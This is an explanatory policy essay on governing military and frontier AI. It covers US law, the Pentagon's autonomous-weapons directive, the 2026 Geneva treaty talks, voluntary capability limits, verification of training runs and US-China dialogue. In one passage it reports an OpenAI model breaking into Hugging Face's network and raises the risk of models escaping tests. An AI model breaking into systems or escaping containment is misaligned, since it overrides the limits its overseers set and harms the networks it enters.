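The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, exempted work under Defense Department contracts unless the system helped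 make decisions about jobs or housing. Legislators had a constitutional reason for such clauses, since a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations.

Developers also have their own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities regardless of who buys it. The companies are more flexible about how models behave. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act, applies to its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The all-lawful-purposes term removes another layer of protection, the vendor's restrictions on use.

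A company can also rewrite its policy. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Commercial competition could therefore lower the safety standard for both the military and civilian versions of a model.

### The Pentagon's directive and the political declarations

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person has to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

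The directive also calls for realistic testing, which could reveal faults in an AI model inside a weapon. But it excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover a model that breaks into computer networks. It also does not limit how a company trains a general-purpose model that the Pentagon might later buy.

Governments have made several political promises about military AI, but none is legally binding. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on its responsible use, which calls for legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Support for such statements has weakened. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed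 a joint declaration, and the United States and China did not.

### Geneva, November 2026

The most serious attempt at binding rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

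The idea had broad support. In October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027, and a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee suggested a draft by 2028. But the conference worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision.

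| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| A legally binding protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, with wide support |
| A document with binding and non-binding parts | France |
| An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol | Germany |
| Opposition to binding rules | Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey |
| Five more years of talks on optional guidelines | United States |
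| No formal negotiations | Russia |

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It had said in an earlier paper that the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. American diplomats have argued for years that autonomous weapons could strike more precisely and so spare civilians. If so, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Most of these positions come from *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

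JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments said the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Under existing law, an attack that would cause excessive harm to civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine selects the target. But the law does not settle how well a commander must understand the software before trusting it to choose.

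On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda, and delegates had to continue informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the final night. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide later whether it should be binding.

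Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the talks, called the agreement a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

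Supporters of a treaty could try to bypass Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a procedure under Article 8 of the convention that lets a majority of members, at least 65, call a negotiating conference. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. But some of them might hesitate to bypass the major military powers, and a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

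### Why the weapons texts leave training alone

Even a binding agreement in Geneva would do little to slow the development of frontier models. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. The draft would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also recommends limits on the types of targets and on the area and duration of an attack.

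Only a few of the draft's provisions come close to addressing model training. Under the draft, states should try to reduce bias in data sets, and a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly through real-time machine learning without human intervention. Designers and developers must take the prohibitions into account, but the draft sets no limit on compute or on a model's general abilities.

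This follows from the draft's subject. A frontier model is not a weapon when its developer trains it, and may become part of one only years later. It can also help plan a campaign or break into a network without firing at anything. The laws of war mainly govern how states and fighters behave in armed conflict, while a developer trains its models in peacetime, mostly for civilian customers. Rules on training would affect those customers too, which would give governments with large AI industries another reason to object. The draft already recognizes commercial secrecy as a reason for states to withhold information about their legal reviews of weapons.

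### Limits among firms

Developers could set their own limits on training. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

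Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each correct fragment a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had spent months practicing attacks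 on computer networks. The limit would not reflect that difference, which would certainly matter to an intelligence agency.

A capability limit on the base model would at least cover any military copy of it, whatever the contract said about use. But the limit would be voluntary, and a government could offer to pay for a model above it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic suggests that officials might also try to force a company to supply one. The Pentagon could also train a model itself if Congress funded the core training facility that the Pentagon requested for 2027. A capability limit would therefore hold only if governments accepted it both when buying models and when training their own.

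Companies that agree to hold back also risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will need more than similar opinions to prove an agreement, and American courts generally protect joint efforts to persuade the government.

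A detailed pact on capabilities would be easier to challenge under antitrust law, and good intentions might not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not bid against each other on price because cheap work would endanger the public.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*.

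The Defense Production Act already offers one possible way around the problem. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and companies that follow them gain a defense against antitrust claims. To use this for a slowdown, an administration would have to decide that slowing down was good for national defense, and Hegseth's AI strategy is based on the opposite assumption.

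### The dispute over military exemptions

*Recital 24* of the EU's AI Act justifies the exclusion of military AI on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Civilian rules are also poorly suited to combat, since an army cannot publish the weaknesses of its sensors the way a bank can explain why it refused a loan. Outside inspections increase the risk that secrets will leak. A country that restricted only its own forces could also fall behind a rival that did not.

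Military AI is also subject to rules. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory".

Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Besliu that it is too late to check a military system when it enters civilian use, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model. Procurement standards do not fully solve this problem, since they mainly serve the buyer. An army wants to know whether a system will do its job, and has less reason to ask what would happen if police later used it. Military officials can also relax their own standards, as the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has the power to do.

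Some dangers are the same whether the customer is military or commercial. A model that escaped from a military test could do as much damage as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, and military secrecy might delay the warning to everyone else.

The arguments for an exemption are strongest for the use of AI in combat, where secrecy matters most and the laws of war already apply. They are weaker for training and security. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities and guard it against theft would not restrict how commanders fight, and it would help the army keep the model from its enemies. Legislators could keep those duties for military models and have government testers with security clearances do the inspections. This would delay each delivery somewhat, though probably by much less time than the Pentagon already spends preparing a new supplier's model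 for its networks.

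## What a limit on both races would have to verify

A government can send its own testers to inspect a military AI model, but a rival government has little reason to believe their reports. A limit that binds competing states therefore needs a way for each to check the others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines when states have agreed on such checks, and its findings suggest that they are unlikely to do so for AI.

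### What inspectors find and what they give away

An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating. The same information could help an enemy in a war, so states also want to reveal as little as possible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect how hard it is to meet both needs.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The harder this is, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, how it is made and stored, and how quickly its owners could convert a civilian version into a military one. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks, so an intelligence service can recognize one from a distance, but a microbe looks the same in a vaccine plant as in a weapons laboratory.

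Integration is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection of it would reveal. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns hardly anything about the country's tanks, but one at a drone factory may see valuable trade secrets and parts used in many other military drones.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since about 1760:

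- **Vehicles and vessels:** airplanes, helicopters, airships, armored vehicles, motor vehicles, railcars, ships and submarines
- **Conventional weapons:** firearms, machine guns, artillery, explosives, torpedoes, cruise missiles, lasers and air defenses
- **Other technologies:** rockets, hypersonic vehicles, drones, spacecraft, cyber weapons, and nuclear, chemical and biological technology

Some of these changed so much over time that they count more than once, which makes 29 cases.

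| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits that each side could check by satellite |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear fuel | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| High | High | 16 | Warships | Treaties in 1922 and 1930 without inspections |
| Low | High | 5 | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970 | Three failed rounds of talks |

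A technology can become easier to control over time, as missiles did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow rejected the inspections Washington wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

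The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans feared that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Bad relations might also explain the failure, but the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, while the first round of anti-satellite talks was making no progress. This comparison is the best evidence for the theory because the governments and the period are the same in both cases.

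None of the five cases in the last row produced an agreement with working verification. The only treaty among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same row because military and civilian AI look alike and both will be used almost everywhere.

This forecast goes beyond their data. Their 24 technologies do not include AI as a whole, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons. They quickly rated some of the excluded technologies and gave semiconductors and high-performance computers low distinguishability and high integration. But they did not treat the absence of agreements on these as evidence, since states had never had much reason to limit them.

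### Large training runs as a test of the forecast

Training is the stage of AI development that outsiders can see most easily. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule that the United States has abandoned. An Nvidia H200 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so training takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

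The developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. An operation of that size is hard to hide. If the developer split the work among ten sites, each would need only 4.5 megawatts, and the work could pass for ordinary data center activity.

However, inspectors cannot see what the training is for. A model for banks and a model for an army need the same kinds of chips, buildings and power supply, and converting one into the other may begin with copying a file. If inspectors had to distinguish military training from civilian training, AI would be about as hard to control as Vaynman and Volpe predict.

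In one respect, a limit on both races is easier to verify than a limit on the commercial race alone. If the rule covers every training run above a certain size, inspectors need to know only how large a run is. If military work were exempt, they would also have to determine each run's purpose, and a developer could describe any large run as military.

The close integration of commercial and military AI is still a problem for inspections. The same cluster may train a chatbot one month and analyze intelligence the next, so an inspector who counts its chips could learn about both kinds of work.

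### Why better monitoring can mean better spying

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began, and let monitors follow it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A jointly governed body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each country early warning of what the other was training, but would not require either to stop at a particular level of capability.

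Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, draws three warnings from the history of arms control. The first, which follows Vaynman and Volpe's argument, is that the evidence that a country has complied is hard to separate from its secrets. To check the size of a training run, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts reveal how fast the country could gather computing power in a crisis and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

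Daley also warns that better monitoring technology can make this worse. Suppose a laboratory reports only its total compute each month. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the laboratory runs its experiments, or store them and analyze them years later with better AI. A country that expects this will hand over less, which leaves its rival with more doubts and a reason to demand more access.

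The third warning is that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government based its number on the science. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

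If monitors had a 30% chance of noticing a secret AI training run in any month, a three-month run would escape notice about 34% of the time (0.7³). Supporters of a treaty could argue that a two-in-three chance of getting caught would deter most cheating. Opponents could reply that one undetected run might be enough to win the race. More accurate sensors would change the odds, but the parties to the treaty would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

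Daley proposes several remedies:

- **Filterability.** Monitors should collect proof of compliance separately from other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what they kept and passed on. Chips might use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the training method.
- **Tests of possible loopholes.** Experts should test ways of cheating under conditions both sides have accepted, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as a practical threat.
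- **Joint experiments before a treaty.** Scientists spent two decades developing methods for the nuclear test ban. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.
- **Checks during training.** If monitors find a secret run only after the model is finished, its owner may already have copied it. There should be a quick way to challenge a suspicious run, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the violation.

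Filterability matters most because it could weaken the link between integration and spying that Vaynman and Volpe's forecast depends on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is conjecture whether the method would work against a hostile state. He thinks his remedies could slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

A threshold on compute would also go out of date. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a training run just below the threshold could produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as much compute. Models can also gain new abilities by using more compute on each answer, without further training. Negotiators would have to keep revising the threshold and repeat the political argument each time.

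The proposal assumes that both countries want warning more than they want to surprise each other. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to announce it. The current gap of a few months between the best open-weight and closed models suggests that leads are short, but American or Chinese officials could still believe that the next one will last.

### A model of the temptation to cut corners

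Warning may also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model in which teams take more risks when they know how far ahead or behind they are.

In this model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs time, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

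score = c − s

If the winner chose safety level *s*, the AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own, every team chooses:

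s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

If everyone knows all the capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Cutting safety stops being worthwhile for the second team when the leader chooses:

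s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader with a narrow advantage therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead. The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows the capabilities | Risk if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

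More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the risk, and knowledge raises it most where enmity is low. A larger μ lowers the risk because it makes capability matter more relative to corner-cutting.

The percentages are not estimates for real AI, because the model has a single winner who takes everything, while Anthropic and OpenAI can both have customers and armies can keep competing for decades. Its teams also cannot make or enforce promises about safety. But the model does show a weakness in an agreement that only gives warning. Monitors who report the size of a rival's training run reveal something about Δ, and nothing in the agreement stops the leader from responding with a lower *s*. A minimum testing standard would address that, if each side could check that the other met it.

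### Two linked races with an exemption

Armstrong and his colleagues modeled one race. When there are two, a limit on one can fail because of work done for the other. Suppose AI firms have been training two new generations of models a year and agree to train only one, but the agreement exempts military work. If the firms use the same base model for military and civilian customers, they can still train the second generation as military work and sell it to both.

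Let *p* be the share of the canceled training that defense ministries pay the firms to do anyway. Let *k* be the share of the resulting progress that reaches commercial products. Then:

military generations per year = 1 + p

commercial generations per year = 1 + k × p

Without an agreement, both would advance by six generations in three years. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Canceled training that ministries pay for (*p*) | Progress that reaches commercial products (*k*) | Military generations after three years | Commercial generations after three years |
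|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 3 | 3 |
| Half | None | 4.5 | 3 |
| All | None | 6 | 3 |
| All | Half | 6 | 4.5 |
| All | All | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, the agreement has no effect on either race. This is plausible because *k* is probably high. A developer that has trained a better base model for an army can sell it to banks at little extra cost. Even if the contract forbids this, the developer's engineers have learned how to build the next model. Other firms would suspect this and look for military contracts of their own.

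At present *p* would be close to zero, since commercial customers and investors pay for almost all frontier training. The agreement could raise it. A defense ministry now gets each new generation without paying for its development. If firms slowed down, the ministry could get a canceled generation only by paying for it, and would have a strong reason to do so if it thought a rival's military was still advancing. The $46 billion the Pentagon requested for its own AI infrastructure suggests how much officials might ask for, although Congress seems unlikely to provide it.

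Counting military training toward the limit would close this gap, but only if governments accepted the limit as well as firms.

### Which safety limits one rule could cover

Limits on training, testing and security could probably apply to both races. Limits on a model's behavior and permitted use probably could not.

| Stage | What a foreign inspector would need to see | What else the inspector might learn | One rule for both races? |
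|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Number of chips and how long they ran | How fast a country could expand its AI program | Yes, if military runs count |
| Testing and security | Test results and protections against theft | Weak points in the model and its defenses | Yes, mostly through national inspectors |
| Model behavior | Answers from the military copy | What the armed forces ask it to do | Probably not |
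| Permitted use | Records of military operations | Targets, plans and methods | Probably not |

The civilian and military versions of a model share their training, so a rule on training covers both, and checking compliance doesn't require access to a battlefield.

Testing has a similar advantage, but experts do not agree on what would count as proof. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare it with a Cold War missile treaty in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a dangerous model before it did harm. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to persuade all the experts, let alone a rival government.

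States could still require the same tests at home and share their testing methods while keeping detailed results secret. They would have to trust each other more than under a training limit, but each would also benefit from following the rule itself, since a model that escapes from a laboratory harms its own country first. The same reasoning applies to protecting models from theft. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other inspect its defenses, but each has good reason to guard its models anyway.

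Commercial and military customers need models that refuse different requests. A bank's chatbot should refuse to plan a cyberattack, but a military cyber unit may have legal orders to plan one. A developer can retrain the military copy of a model after an inspection. To detect this, a foreign inspector would have to test the copy in service, and the results would reveal what the armed forces had prepared it to do.

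This problem is worse for rules on permitted use. A ban on fully autonomous strikes may be worth having, but to prove compliance, a country would have to show a rival how it carried out particular strikes. Such rules are more likely to work within one country, through contracts, courts and legislatures, than between enemies.

### Regulating conduct instead

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could try to control how states use AI instead of what they build. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach to chemical and biological weapons. It banned using them in war, which enemies were likely to notice, but let states keep making them.

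A rule against AI-driven cyberattacks on hospitals could work similarly. The victims would know an attack had happened, and nobody would need to inspect a data center. But investigators might take months to identify the attacker, and the response would come after the damage. Conduct rules also would not slow either race or prevent an accident during training or testing.

A rule that a person must approve every attack is harder to enforce, because a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a program chose the target, and the evidence of which one did would be in the attacker's own computers. The expert group that will continue the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons until 2028 therefore faces much of the same verification problem as negotiators working on training limits.

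### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have started talking about AI but have announced no limits on training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations.

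President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. He and President Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

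Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China supports talks with the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance.

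The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. Such measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits, as Fujimoto and Benz explain. Because each country decides what to report, the channel avoids most of the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy, but it cannot reveal cheating. Two days before the presidents met again, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

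Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that he said could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

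The agreement's terms are unclear. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second phrase would exclude many smaller strikes. He did not say whether a person must approve each target or only the operation as a whole. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

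Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. His government had tightened its chip rules in the week of the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
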